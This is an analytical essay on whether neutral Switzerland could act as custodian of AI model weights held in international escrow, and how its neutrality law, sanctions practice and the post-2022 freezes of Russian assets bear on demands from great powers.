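# Swiss neutrality under pressure: how far could a neutral state refuse great-power demands for AI weights in its care?

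## Why might a neutral state be asked to hold AI weights, and what could others demand of it?

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Kimi K3, one of the largest models, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees. Some plans for international agreements on AI would therefore place copies with a trusted third party, and neutral states are natural candidates. Switzerland is the obvious choice because it already houses the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own together. It also has long experience of keeping things for foreigners and of powerful governments asking for them.

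### Why a state would want a copy

Very few countries can build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such models, and that the cost of the most advanced ones multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Most states will never compete at this level. An international agreement might ask the few that could to refrain for the sake of safety, and they would want something in return. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless it also provides access to AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology.

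Users usually reach an AI model through a connection to the developer's own machines, and in June 2026 that access failed. The US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and without a contractual remedy. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the restrictions ended on 30 June, after less than three weeks. The episode shows that such a cutoff can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it will. Writing about Sweden, AMC Insights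 (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, concluded that a foreign government can revoke the strongest cyber capability available to Europe whenever it likes.

A copy beyond the producing state's reach would survive such an order, but the producer has good reasons not to give that copy to the dependent state itself. Users who have downloaded weights can copy, modify and share them without the developer's knowledge, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this loss of control as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal protection is also weak once weights are public, citing Meta's licence for its downloadable models, which prohibited military applications but allegedly did not stop military users. A holder trusted by both sides is therefore appealing, because the producer can keep its model closed in ordinary times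 and the dependent state knows that a copy exists in case its access ends.

A cheaper alternative is to rely on models whose weights anyone can download. How well they substitute for closed models depends on the gap in capability. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes measured that gap for Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On 41 recent software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. In a simulated company network of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. That difference would matter to a state worried about its cyber defence. But the gap is narrowing, which makes a copy in escrow worth less. Unless someone updates the deposit, the beneficiary would also soon be left with an outdated model.

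### How an escrow of weights would work

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines an escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. In an escrow for weights, the depositor hands them over, the custodian keeps them, and the beneficiary is entitled to them under agreed conditions. The host state is the state where the custodian is located. Other governments will direct their demands to it even if it has no part in the contract.

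A deposit of weights alone may not be enough to get a service running. In *What is AI escrow?*, Codekeeper, which sells escrow to businesses, lists training data, prompts, workflow configurations and deployment settings along with the weights. The custodian would also have to check that the files are the promised model, presumably by running it on agreed tests, since a depositor could otherwise hand in something weaker.

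Security is the weak point in storing weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that they knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand serious attacks by a state with competent hackers. Encryption helps, because a thief who copies an encrypted file cannot read it without the keys. In one design, "model locking", the AI chips encrypt the weights during training, and the model stays unusable outside approved hardware until an oversight body grants a key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a way to slow deployment. Harack and colleagues mention a variant for data leaving a monitored site, in which two rival parties each hold keys and a neutral party holds a further set. The same arrangement would suit an escrow, because a custodian with all the files but only one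 of the three sets of keys could not open them, whoever asked.

The release condition is the hardest part of a weight escrow to write. A date is easy to verify and a public cut-off of service nearly as easy, but someone has to judge whether there has been "a serious breach of the agreement". Patell and Guest face a similar problem in their scheme, where the United States deposits something valuable as a pledge of good behaviour. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an ill-intentioned depositor can wait for it. The most useful trigger for releasing weights is that the producer's government has cut off the beneficiary, but that government will by then be the one most determined to prevent the release. The host is therefore at least as likely to face pressure from the depositor's own government as from that government's rivals.

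At handover, the custodian might give the beneficiary a copy of the weights, after which it has no control over how the beneficiary uses them. Or it might keep the weights and let the beneficiary send questions to a model running on the custodian's machines, so that it can cut off access later. The second option needs a lot of hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski say Kimi K3 needs 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which such models run.

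A similar arrangement already exists in Switzerland, at least on paper. In April 2025 Microsoft promised its European customers that it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure Swiss repository and give European partners the legal rights to use it if needed, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Techzine's *Microsoft invests heavily in Europe due to Trump* reported that Microsoft had in mind an order to suspend its European cloud services, and that it promised to fight any such order in court and to include that promise in its contracts with European governments. The deposit is source code, not weights, and Microsoft wrote the terms itself. Because Microsoft is an American company, an order to suspend its services could also come with a second order forbidding it to honour the arrangement, and keeping the code in Switzerland would not protect it from that.

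### Who has proposed a neutral holder

Few detailed proposals exist for a neutral holder of weights. Most related work concerns neutral places for checking AI systems, and the fullest accounts come from research on how one state could verify that another is keeping an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "mutually trusted data center", one that all parties are confident will not leak sensitive information about the work it runs. If an agreement banned very large training runs, for example, a state would declare what its chips had been doing, and the trusted site would repeat a sample of that work and report only whether the result matched the declaration. Trust in the site is important because the model's code and weights would have to enter it.

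Scher and Thiergart mention location only once, in passing, as potentially "new construction in a neutral country", and write far more about the hardware. The rival states would suspect that one of the many firms in the chip supply chain had planted a weakness, and Scher and Thiergart think that mutual confidence might take years of joint work. To get around this, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust such a machine as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. That would suit a neutral host, which would not need its own chip industry to vouch for the hardware on its territory.

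Harack and colleagues give the neutral site a more specific job. They sketch a pair of data centres with hardware that both sides have inspected, one in the territory of the state under scrutiny and the other "in neutral territory". The first produces cryptographic commitments, which are sealed fingerprints of its data that it cannot alter afterwards, and the second does the checking. They do not name a neutral state, and the site does not hold anything for later release. But while a rival's weights were inside it, the host would face most of the demands that an escrow host would.

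Patell and Guest describe something closer to a true escrow, but for chips. The United States would house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely. If it then turned on its adversaries, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today. They also note that a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take the chips back by force. Their partial answer is that the host should destroy the chips as soon as it sees the attack begin, so that the attacker would have to strike both places at once. This would make a neutral host a military target.

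Only one of these schemes names Switzerland. In *The Trust Layer*, Gretzinger proposes a body with its legal seat in Switzerland and its data centres inside the European Union. Its member states would own it, possibly together with the regulated private infrastructures that depend on it. Developers would load their weights into secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot extract. Today one company and one government can withdraw access on their own. Under this scheme, withdrawal would require a decision under a charter that the withdrawing party had signed.

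Gretzinger acknowledges that the enclaves depend on firmware from chipmakers such as Intel and AMD, which are subject to American law, and he expects open alternatives to take five to seven years. American export controls apply to companies and relationships wherever the machines are, so a body that served both the American and Chinese spheres would probably be illegal from the start. He therefore limits the scheme to democratic countries at first. He also thinks that Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions in 2022 reduced the credibility the scheme relies on. The result is a neutral charter for one camp, which is much less than the verification papers describe.

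### What Switzerland wants

The Swiss government has not offered to hold anyone's weights, but it is seeking a related role as a secure host for international bodies. In December 2025 it made "digital host state" one of three focus themes for 2026, alongside digital sovereignty and an electronic identity card, in a strategy that binds the federal administration. The theme, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026* (2025), includes strengthening International Geneva, the cluster of international organisations in that city, in cyber resilience, data centre security and cloud infrastructure. Secure hosting for international bodies differs from holding one power's most valuable software against another's wishes, and from hosting "digital embassies", where states keep their own data abroad, but it requires much the same buildings and skills.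 Two other relevant Swiss assets are Apertus, a fully open Swiss model that ICT4Peace presents as a public good, and the International Computing and AI Network, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a scheme for pooling computing power, data and talent across countries.

The Swiss government confirmed in January that it intends to host a world summit on AI in Geneva, the successor to the one in New Delhi in February 2026. The money will come from the existing budget and third parties, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In July the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, announced the dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, and named the participation of developing countries as one of the Swiss concerns, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The outline followed in August, with the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust",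 a cost of nearly six million francs, and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). In September Rösti was confident of success despite what Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called a rather small budget. Later that month an industry gathering in Lausanne on digital trust and sovereignty carried the official label "Road to Geneva", according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Custody of weights appears in neither of the summit's two announced priorities, which are AI as a driver of innovation and its reliable and responsible use.

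### Four demands

If Switzerland did become the host, a powerful state could want four different things from it.

- Hand over the asset: Washington asks the Swiss authorities to surrender the weights of a Chinese model that Beijing has deposited in Geneva.
- Freeze it: a producing state cuts off a beneficiary, which triggers the release, and then asks Switzerland to stop the custodian from carrying it out.
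- Disclose who holds what: a government asks which states have deposited weights, which may claim them, and who has used the model so far.
- Deny the host what it needs to operate: a great power forbids its companies to sell, repair or update the chips on which the custodian runs the models.

The host can refuse a handover simply by keeping the weights locked. If it complies, no later court ruling or change of government can bring a copy back. The host can also make sure in advance that it is unable to comply, by holding only some of the keys.

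With a freeze, the host instead complies by withholding the weights, and to refuse, it must let a release go ahead over a great power's objection. A freeze on weights is less moderate than it looks, because the harm can be permanent even though ownership doesn't change and the host can lift the freeze later. Freezing a bank account hurts the owner of the money, but a depositor of weights normally still has the original and loses nothing. The harm instead falls on the beneficiary, which loses the one thing it bargained for, and loses it for good if the freeze lasts until the model is out of date. A host that would never surrender a deposit might agree to a freeze quite easily, even though this would also defeat the purpose of the escrow.

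Disclosure leaves the weights where they are, but nobody can take the information back. The host can keep it secret only if every person and company that knows it does the same, and some of them will be under foreign law. Gretzinger cites the legal director of Microsoft France, who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that no contract could guarantee that French public-sector data held in French data centres would be protected from American legal process. A government with such legal power over a company does not need to ask the host. The best protection is for the custodian not to have the information, and enclaves that prevent the developer from seeing which users ask which questions partly achieve this.

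Denial is hardly a demand, because the great power addresses it to its own companies and the host has nothing to refuse. The host can only endure the effects or give way on one of the other three points to end them. How severe the effects are depends on what the custodian does. Encrypted files in a vault need little more than electricity and an occasional change of disks. A site that runs models for its beneficiaries needs dozens of accelerators for a single large model, along with spare parts and software updates, and nearly all of these come from companies that a great power can instruct.

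## What does neutrality oblige Switzerland to do, and what does it leave open?

Neutrality is the main reason to consider Switzerland as a custodian, but it settles fewer of the four demands than one might expect. Its binding part, the law of neutrality, applies only while states are at war with each other. If Washington asked for a Chinese deposit in peacetime, or cut off a beneficiary in a trade dispute and wanted the release stopped, that law would hardly apply. The Swiss government would rely on its neutrality policy instead, which leaves it largely free to decide.

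### Law and policy

The fullest official account of what neutrality requires and what it leaves open is the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»* (2024), a dispatch advising parliament to oppose a popular initiative for stricter neutrality. States developed the law of neutrality by custom during the nineteenth century and wrote much of it into two Hague Conventions in 1907, which Switzerland joined in 1910. A neutral state has the right to inviolable territory, to armed self-defence, and to trade freely as long as the trade does not serve military purposes. In return, it must keep belligerents from using its territory, as far as can reasonably be expected. It must not support them militarily or supply them with war-related goods from state-owned stocks. Private companies may export such goods, but if the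 state restricts those exports, it must restrict them for both sides. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) explains on its page *Neutrality* (2026) that none of this applies to civil wars or to operations authorised by the UN Security Council.

A permanently neutral state must also avoid, in peacetime, anything that would make it impossible to meet its obligations in a war. Switzerland therefore cannot join an alliance with a mutual defence clause or let foreign troops be stationed on its soil. A custody agreement could conflict with the same rule, although no Swiss text discusses one. If the Swiss state promised to hand over weights whenever the release condition was met, and the beneficiary was at war by then, keeping the promise might count as forbidden military support. The agreement would need an exception for war, which the beneficiary would probably oppose.

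Neutrality policy covers what Switzerland does beyond its legal duties so that other states believe in and respect its neutrality. For instance, Switzerland might avoid high-level meetings with a government at war, although the law allows them. The Swiss government has far more discretion in setting this policy than in interpreting the law.

Switzerland may also give up neutrality altogether. The European great powers recognised its neutrality as perpetual in 1815, but the Swiss government holds that international law does not oblige the country to remain neutral. Good faith requires Switzerland to give other states proper notice and not to change its status abruptly just before or during a war, unless it is attacked. Most Swiss constitutional scholars think that abandoning neutrality would also take a constitutional amendment, and so a popular vote. A depositor is therefore fairly well protected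 against a sudden change of status, but can be less sure how a neutral Switzerland would use its discretion.

### The Hague rules that matter to a custodian

The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) deals with war on land, and its drafters had troops, munitions and telegraph stations in mind, but several of its articles are still relevant to data centres.

Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable. In *Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2021), the foreign ministry (FDFA) applied this to computers, saying that belligerents may not damage a neutral's data networks in the course of their operations. The ministry also holds that, even in peacetime, sovereignty protects public and private computer infrastructure on a state's territory against unauthorised intrusion. In the Swiss view, a state that broke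 into a custodian's servers in Geneva would therefore breach international law, whoever owned the servers. Under Article 10, a neutral that resists a violation of its neutrality, even by force, does not commit a hostile act.

Other articles restrict what belligerents may do on neutral territory. They may not move troops or convoys of munitions or supplies across it (Article 2). They may not set up a wireless station there to communicate with their forces, or use one that they built before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages (Article 3). Under Article 5, the neutral state must not allow any of these acts on its territory.

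The rules on trade and communication are much looser. Under Article 7, a neutral has no duty to stop the export or transport of arms, or of "anything which can be of use to an army". Under Article 8, it has no duty to restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether these belong to the state, companies or individuals. If it does restrict either area, Article 9 requires it to treat both belligerents impartially. It must also ensure that private owners of cables and wireless equipment do the same. Article 9 does not extend this duty to private arms exporters, so whether the state must ensure a private custodian's impartiality depends on whether the custodian is more like a cable company or an arms exporter.

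The Convention applies only if all the belligerents are parties to it (Article 20), but the Swiss foreign ministry regards these rules as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the Convention.

### How Switzerland came to impose sanctions

Freezing a deposit would most likely fall under sanctions law, and the Hague rules do not address economic sanctions. The Swiss Federal Council concludes that the law of neutrality neither requires nor forbids them. Swiss practice on sanctions has therefore changed over time.

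When Switzerland joined the League of Nations in 1920, it accepted the League's economic sanctions but not its military ones. In 1938, as war approached in Europe, it withdrew from the economic sanctions too, with the League Council's approval. During the Cold War it stayed out of the United Nations and kept its distance from European integration, yet in 1951 it informally agreed to take part in the Western embargo against the communist bloc. So even in its strictest period, Swiss neutrality allowed quiet cooperation with one side.

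Switzerland openly changed its practice on sanctions in 1990, when it adopted the Security Council's sanctions against Iraq over the attack on Kuwait, although it was not yet a UN member. A 1993 government report set out the doctrine that still applies. Under it, neutrality does not apply to Security Council measures, and Switzerland may join economic sanctions outside the UN after weighing all the interests in each case. Switzerland first adopted EU sanctions during the Kosovo conflict of 1998 and 1999, but it left out the oil embargo against Yugoslavia because it classed oil as a war-related good and so judged that the law of neutrality ruled out joining.

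The Embargo Act of 2002 allows the government to enforce sanctions adopted by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) or Switzerland's most important trading partners, if they serve compliance with international law. Switzerland must adopt UN sanctions because it has been a UN member since 2002, but the government can adopt the others in full, in part or not at all. The Act does not authorise Switzerland to devise its own sanctions, though the government can impose its own measures, chiefly diplomatic ones, under Article 184 of the Constitution.

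The Embargo Act's condition about international law matters to a custodian. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied an export restriction that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. If Washington asked Switzerland to block a release in support of such a restriction, the Act would probably not be a sufficient legal basis, because the beneficiary need not have broken any international rule. This is a reading of the Act's wording that no authority has tested. The position would be quite different if the beneficiary had invaded a neighbour and the EU had imposed sanctions on it.

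Two cases suggest that Switzerland holds back when it is acting as an intermediary. In 2011 it adopted only some of the EU's additional sanctions against Iran, partly because it was representing the interests of the United States and Iran to each other. In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, Switzerland chaired the OSCE and was trying to mediate. It fully adopted only the EU measures on not recognising the annexation, and otherwise acted only to stop others from evading EU sanctions through Switzerland. Custody of weights might give it a similar reason for restraint. But in 2022 the government adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, explaining that the violations were more serious and that Russia was no longer willing to negotiate.

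Sanctions can also trigger the equal-treatment rule. When Switzerland restricts exports of war-related goods to one belligerent, it must also restrict them to the other. After 2022 it therefore limited exports to Ukraine of dual-use goods meant for a military user. If the government classed model weights as war-related, a ban on supplying them to an aggressor's army would also cover the victim's army.

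### Who decides, and three readings of neutrality

The Swiss Constitution mentions neutrality but deliberately leaves it undefined. Article 173 tells parliament, and Article 185 tells the Federal Council, the seven-member government, to take measures to safeguard it. According to the FDFA's *Faktenblatt Neutralität in der Bundesverfassung*, the assembly that prepared the federal state in 1847 refused to list neutrality among the state's purposes because it saw neutrality as a means of preserving independence. Article 54 sets out the aims of foreign policy, which include respect for human rights and the peaceful co-existence of peoples, as quoted in SwissCommunity's *As war rages in Europe, Switzerland is wrestling with its neutrality*.

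The Federal Council infers from this that it should adapt neutrality to circumstances. Its best argument is that great-power rivalry so often paralyses the Security Council that states increasingly adopt sanctions outside it. A small country depends on other states keeping the rules, and the government expects that Switzerland would damage its reputation, economy and security if it alone in Western Europe ignored EU sanctions. It adds that neutrality protects a country only while other states respect it, which they will do only if they find it understandable and useful. This may be sound foreign policy, but it is awkward for a depositor, because a government that may adjust its neutrality to serve Swiss interests may also give way to a great power when doing so serves those interests.

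Supporters of a strict reading mainly argue that neutrality should not bend to outside pressure. The Swiss Federal Council's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026), the official booklet for voters, includes the Neutrality Initiative committee's argument that neutrality protects Switzerland only if it is credible and reliable, and that the country should not interpret it "flexibly" under pressure from outside. The committee also rejected sanctions as such, arguing that they rarely hit those responsible and often hit civilians. The claim about pressure has some support outside the campaign. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* describes the government as adopting the EU's sanctions in 2022 after a brief hesitation and under international pressure. A government bound by a strict rule can answer such pressure by truthfully saying that it is unable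 to comply, which a government with discretion cannot do.

A third view is that a neutral state should side with the victim of aggression. The legal scholar Thomas Cottier, whom the Federal Council cites, considers the law of neutrality obsolete since the UN Charter of 1945. The Charter forbids aggressive war, so on this view the warring parties are no longer equals in law and a third state has no reason to treat them alike. Ignazio Cassis, then president of the Confederation, came close to this view in 2022, though without calling the law obsolete. He said that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral" (Peter, 2022, *Questions over Swiss neutrality*).

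The Federal Council replies that most international lawyers disagree with Cottier. According to state practice and the prevailing doctrine, the law of neutrality continues to apply even after grave breaches of the UN Charter, as long as the Security Council has not acted against the lawbreaker. Switzerland also expressly kept its neutrality when it applied to join the UN. The United States and China, the states most likely to deposit weights in Switzerland, can both veto Security Council decisions, so the Security Council will not act against either of them. In a war between the two, the law of neutrality would therefore bind Switzerland regardless of which had attacked. Switzerland could condemn the aggressor and join sanctions, but it could not help the victim's army.

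### The vote of September 2026

The initiative's sponsors handed in 129,806 valid signatures in April 2024. They proposed a new Article 54a, which would have had four parts:

- Swiss neutrality is perpetual and armed.
- Switzerland joins no military or defence alliance, and cooperates with one only if someone attacks it directly or prepares to.
- It takes no part in wars between other states and imposes no non-military coercive measures on belligerent states, apart from its UN obligations and measures to stop others from evading foreign sanctions.
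- It uses its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts, and is available as a mediator.

Parliament opposed the text by 124 votes to 65 in the lower house and 29 to 10 in the upper. The upper house had earlier preferred a counter-proposal that, Swissinfo reported, would have put perpetual and armed neutrality into the Constitution while still allowing sanctions. That version did not reach the ballot. The legal scholar Urs Saxer had objected to both, arguing that eternal promises have no place in a constitution that the people can change at any time (Saxer, 2025).

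On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the neutrality initiative. Every canton voted against it, on a turnout of about 47 per cent, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, was the only party to back it, although part of the left also supported it.

Cassis, now foreign minister, said that the result was not a vote against neutrality and that it allowed Switzerland to go on deciding about sanctions case by case and cooperating with partners on security without joining an alliance, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Much of the Swiss press agreed, and *Le Temps* called the vote a "yes" to the government's way of applying neutrality. The sponsors, however, had asked in the voters' booklet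 whether people wanted Swiss neutrality or war in Switzerland. Céline Amaudruz, a vice-president of the People's Party, argued that the country would keep its credibility as a peacemaker only through perpetual armed neutrality. On that view, rejecting the initiative made Switzerland less useful as a peacemaker.

The result is weaker evidence for the flexible reading than the margin suggests. The Swissinfo analysis found that doubts about the sponsors' motives also counted against the initiative. New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) noted that opponents called it "pro-Russian" and that Moscow had praised it. Some voters who want a more predictable neutrality may have voted no because of those doubts.

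A yes vote would have made deposits only partly safer. Article 54a concerned measures against belligerent states, so it would have had no effect on a demand made in peacetime. The Federal Council pointed out that the wording left unclear whether Switzerland could still sanction individuals and other private parties, and a depositor might well be a company. The exception for evasion could also have hurt a beneficiary. If a great power used sanctions to cut off a country at war, and the custodian then released the model to that country, Switzerland could have treated the release as evasion and stopped it. The initiative would have added a firm rule only against freezes that follow non-UN sanctions against a state at war. Since the initiative failed, the government still decides whether to impose them.

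### A worked example: a great power at war asks to run the model

Suppose two great powers, A and B, are at war. A private Swiss foundation holds a model in a data centre near Geneva, and A's defence ministry asks to use it to plan an offensive. The Hague Conventions do not mention software, and no Swiss document applies them to AI models, so any conclusion about this request rests on inferences, some firmer than others.

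If the model ran on Swiss army machines, Switzerland could not let a belligerent use it. Under the FDFA position paper, a neutral must prevent the parties to a conflict from using systems or networks under its military's control. If a civilian federal agency ran the model, the ban on military support by the state would almost certainly require the same. A belligerent may also not conduct cyber operations against its enemy from installations on Swiss soil, or take control of Swiss computers to do so. So if a belligerent had the model write attack code and launch it from Geneva, Switzerland would have to stop it.

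Switzerland would be free to refuse A, since no rule entitles a belligerent to such a service. Under Article 9, it would have to refuse B as well. But if B had an equally good model at home, a ban on military use would hurt only A, and A would no doubt complain that Switzerland had taken sides.

The law leaves open whether Switzerland must refuse when a private foundation runs the model on commercial terms. Article 7 allows a neutral to let its companies sell shells to A, so one can argue that the neutral may also let them sell advice. Article 8 supports the same argument, because it lets belligerents use private communication lines. But the model would help write the plan, whereas a telegraph company only carries messages that others have written. The work would also take place on Swiss territory, where Switzerland's duties are strictest. Perhaps the best guide is the distinction in Article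 3 between a wireless station open to the public and a purely military one. A service that any customer can use resembles the public station, while machines reserved for A's defence ministry resemble the military one.

If the foundation sent A a copy of the weights, that would be a private export, which Article 7 tolerates, although Swiss export-control law might still prevent it. Running the model for A in Geneva is legally more doubtful, even though a custodian that wants to keep control of a dangerous model would much rather run it than release a copy. A state-owned custodian could not send a copy if weights count as war-related goods, because the state may not supply such goods from its own stocks. Weights might well count, given that the government put oil in that category in 1999.

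It also matters whose model it is. Under Articles 17 and 18, neutral individuals lose the protection of their neutrality if they act in favour of a belligerent. Furnishing supplies does not count, provided that the supplies do not come from the other belligerent's territory. If B had deposited the model and the foundation ran it for A, the people in charge probably could not rely on that exemption, and B could treat them as severely as it would treat A's own nationals for the same act.

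A ban on military use would be hard to enforce. The Swiss foreign ministry concedes that a state can close its airspace to particular aircraft but cannot filter internet traffic in the same targeted way. The enclaves that some designs use to protect customers would make enforcement harder still, because an operator who cannot read the questions cannot tell a military planner from a student. A neutral state has to protect its territory only as far as can reasonably be expected, so Switzerland might not be at fault if A deceived the foundation, though B would be unlikely to accept that excuse.

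States also disagree on the rules themselves. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) reports that only six states, including Switzerland and the United States, had addressed neutrality in their official positions on cyberspace, all of them fairly superficially. China and Russia contested whether the wider law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace at all. Dahinden, in *Swiss Neutrality in the Age of Cyber Warfare*, warns that simple deductions from the law of neutrality will not answer such questions. Switzerland could avoid most of them by suspending every belligerent's access to the model on the day war broke out. Article 9 would allow that, but a beneficiary that had wanted the escrow as insurance against war would lose access just as the war began.

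## What happened to Russian assets in Switzerland after 2022?

The Swiss government decides on sanctions case by case, a freedom that voters left in place in 2026. The hardest test of that freedom came in the last days of February 2022, when Switzerland first declined to freeze Russian assets and then, within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, froze those of everybody on the EU's new lists. It has kept most of them frozen ever since but has refused to confiscate them. A state thinking of depositing AI weights in Geneva would want to know why Switzerland agreed to freeze the assets but not to confiscate them.

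### Four days in February

When the war began, Switzerland's 2014 ordinance against evasion of EU sanctions was still in force. It mainly barred banks and other financial intermediaries from entering into new business with the people it listed, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Switzerland imposes sanctions on Russia*. Their existing accounts stayed open. After Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states, several Western governments imposed new sanctions. The Swiss government condemned the recognition as a breach of international law, but promised only to prevent circumvention and to examine the EU's measures before deciding, as the trade publication Family Wealth Report noted.

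Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February, and the Swiss government at first kept to that approach. On Friday the economics department (EAER) amended the list attached to the 2014 ordinance, with effect from six that evening, as EAER's *Situation in Ukraine* (2022) announced. A Russian whom the EU had just sanctioned could therefore no longer become a client of a Swiss bank, but could still move money out of an existing account. The first response also included travel restrictions.

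The government still refused to freeze any assets over the weekend, and this drew harsh criticism abroad and at home, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs full EU sanctions against Russia*. On Monday 28 February it held an extraordinary meeting and adopted the EU's sanctions packages of 23 and 25 February. It removed the word "circumvention" from the title of its ordinance, and from six that evening it froze the assets of 363 people and four companies, including President Putin, his prime minister and his foreign minister. Switzerland had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft at three that afternoon, except for humanitarian, medical and diplomatic flights.

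The government could act under the Embargo Act without a vote in parliament, and it based the entry bans on people close to Putin directly on the Constitution. Officials only had to rewrite an existing ordinance and lengthen an existing list. Further rounds of sanctions followed in March, and the one that took effect late on 25 March also blocked the Russian central bank's reserves.

The government said the deciding factor was Russia's "unprecedented military attack on a sovereign European country", according to *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022) from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which administers Swiss sanctions. Cassis called the decision a unique and difficult step that was compatible with neutrality. He said the government had delayed because it first had to examine how sanctions might affect Switzerland. Most of the main parties favoured tough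 sanctions, but the Swiss People's Party warned that the country risked its neutral status.

The official reason does not fully explain the change of course. The attack had begun on Thursday, before the government chose the milder course, so something else must have changed by Monday. By then the EU had adopted a second package, the scale of the war had become clearer, and criticism had grown. It is hard to tell from outside which of these mattered most. Either explanation is uncomfortable for future depositors, who can lose access through their own conduct if the government acted on principle, or because others are angry if it acted under pressure.

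### What a freeze did to an owner

A freeze requires no court order. Once a person is on the sanctions list, everyone in Switzerland who holds or manages their assets must block them and report them to SECO without delay. The owner keeps title to the assets but cannot withdraw, sell or use them, and nobody may pay the owner anything new. An intentional breach can bring a year in prison, or five years in a severe case, according to the Swiss chapter of Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

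The freeze also covers companies that a listed person controls or in which listed people hold at least half the shares, and anyone acting on a listed person's behalf. Banks therefore have to judge who actually controls an account. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that a bank needs only a plausible suspicion to report, while SECO must show that control is more likely than not. Dmitry Kalantyrsky, a businessman accused of helping Putin's friend Arkady Rotenberg transfer funds, lost the use of all his accounts after his bank reported suspicious transactions. He failed to get them released, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss court refuses oligarch's frozen fund complaint*. In another case SECO froze a 60 million dollar payment labelled "Gift to Brother". The court agreed that the payment was an attempt to evade the sanctions and that the giver might still control the money.

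Owners could ask SECO to allow particular payments, but SECO interpreted the exceptions narrowly. It refused to let a sanctioned Russian pay an employee £155,000 in outstanding wages, Reich, Rolaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Sanctions 2025*. It also refused payments to the charity fund of a private school in Moscow from the accounts of a Cypriot company controlled by the school's Russian founder. The Federal Administrative Court upheld that refusal, according to The Swiss Times' *No exceptional approval for payments to private school in Moscow* (2023). In the "Gift to Brother" case, the court also ruled out a compromise that would have let the owner keep using the assets under supervision.

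Two rulings from 2026 concern arrangements that resemble an escrow. In one, a firm held crypto-assets for clients connected to a sanctioned man through his nephew. In February 2023 the clients told the firm to transfer the assets to wallets outside its control, and it refused. The Federal Supreme Court held in April 2026 that there were concrete signs of the sanctioned man's indirect control, so the firm had to maintain the freeze and had not broken its contract by refusing. Like an escrow custodian, the firm held digital assets that it could have released in moments, and Swiss sanctions law overrode its contract with the clients.

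The other ruling concerned an Angolan company trying to collect, in Switzerland, legal costs it had been awarded in an arbitration. A sanctioned Russian entity owned 41 per cent of the company and had people on its board and in its management, which was enough to establish control. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that the debt still existed, but that the company could not demand payment while the sanctions lasted and default interest stopped accruing. This applied even if foreign law governed the underlying claim. By the same logic, a sanctioned beneficiary of an escrow would keep its contractual right to the weights, but could not enforce it while the sanctions lasted and would get no compensation for the delay.

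### How owners got off the list

A listed person can ask the economics department for removal, then appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and finally to the Federal Supreme Court. The department had counted eleven appeals by April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss ministry says 11 appeals filed against Russia sanctions*. The authorities bear the burden of proof in court, but they need only show that their case is the more plausible one. The courts do not grant listed people the presumption of innocence, because they consider sanctions political, with little or no punitive character.

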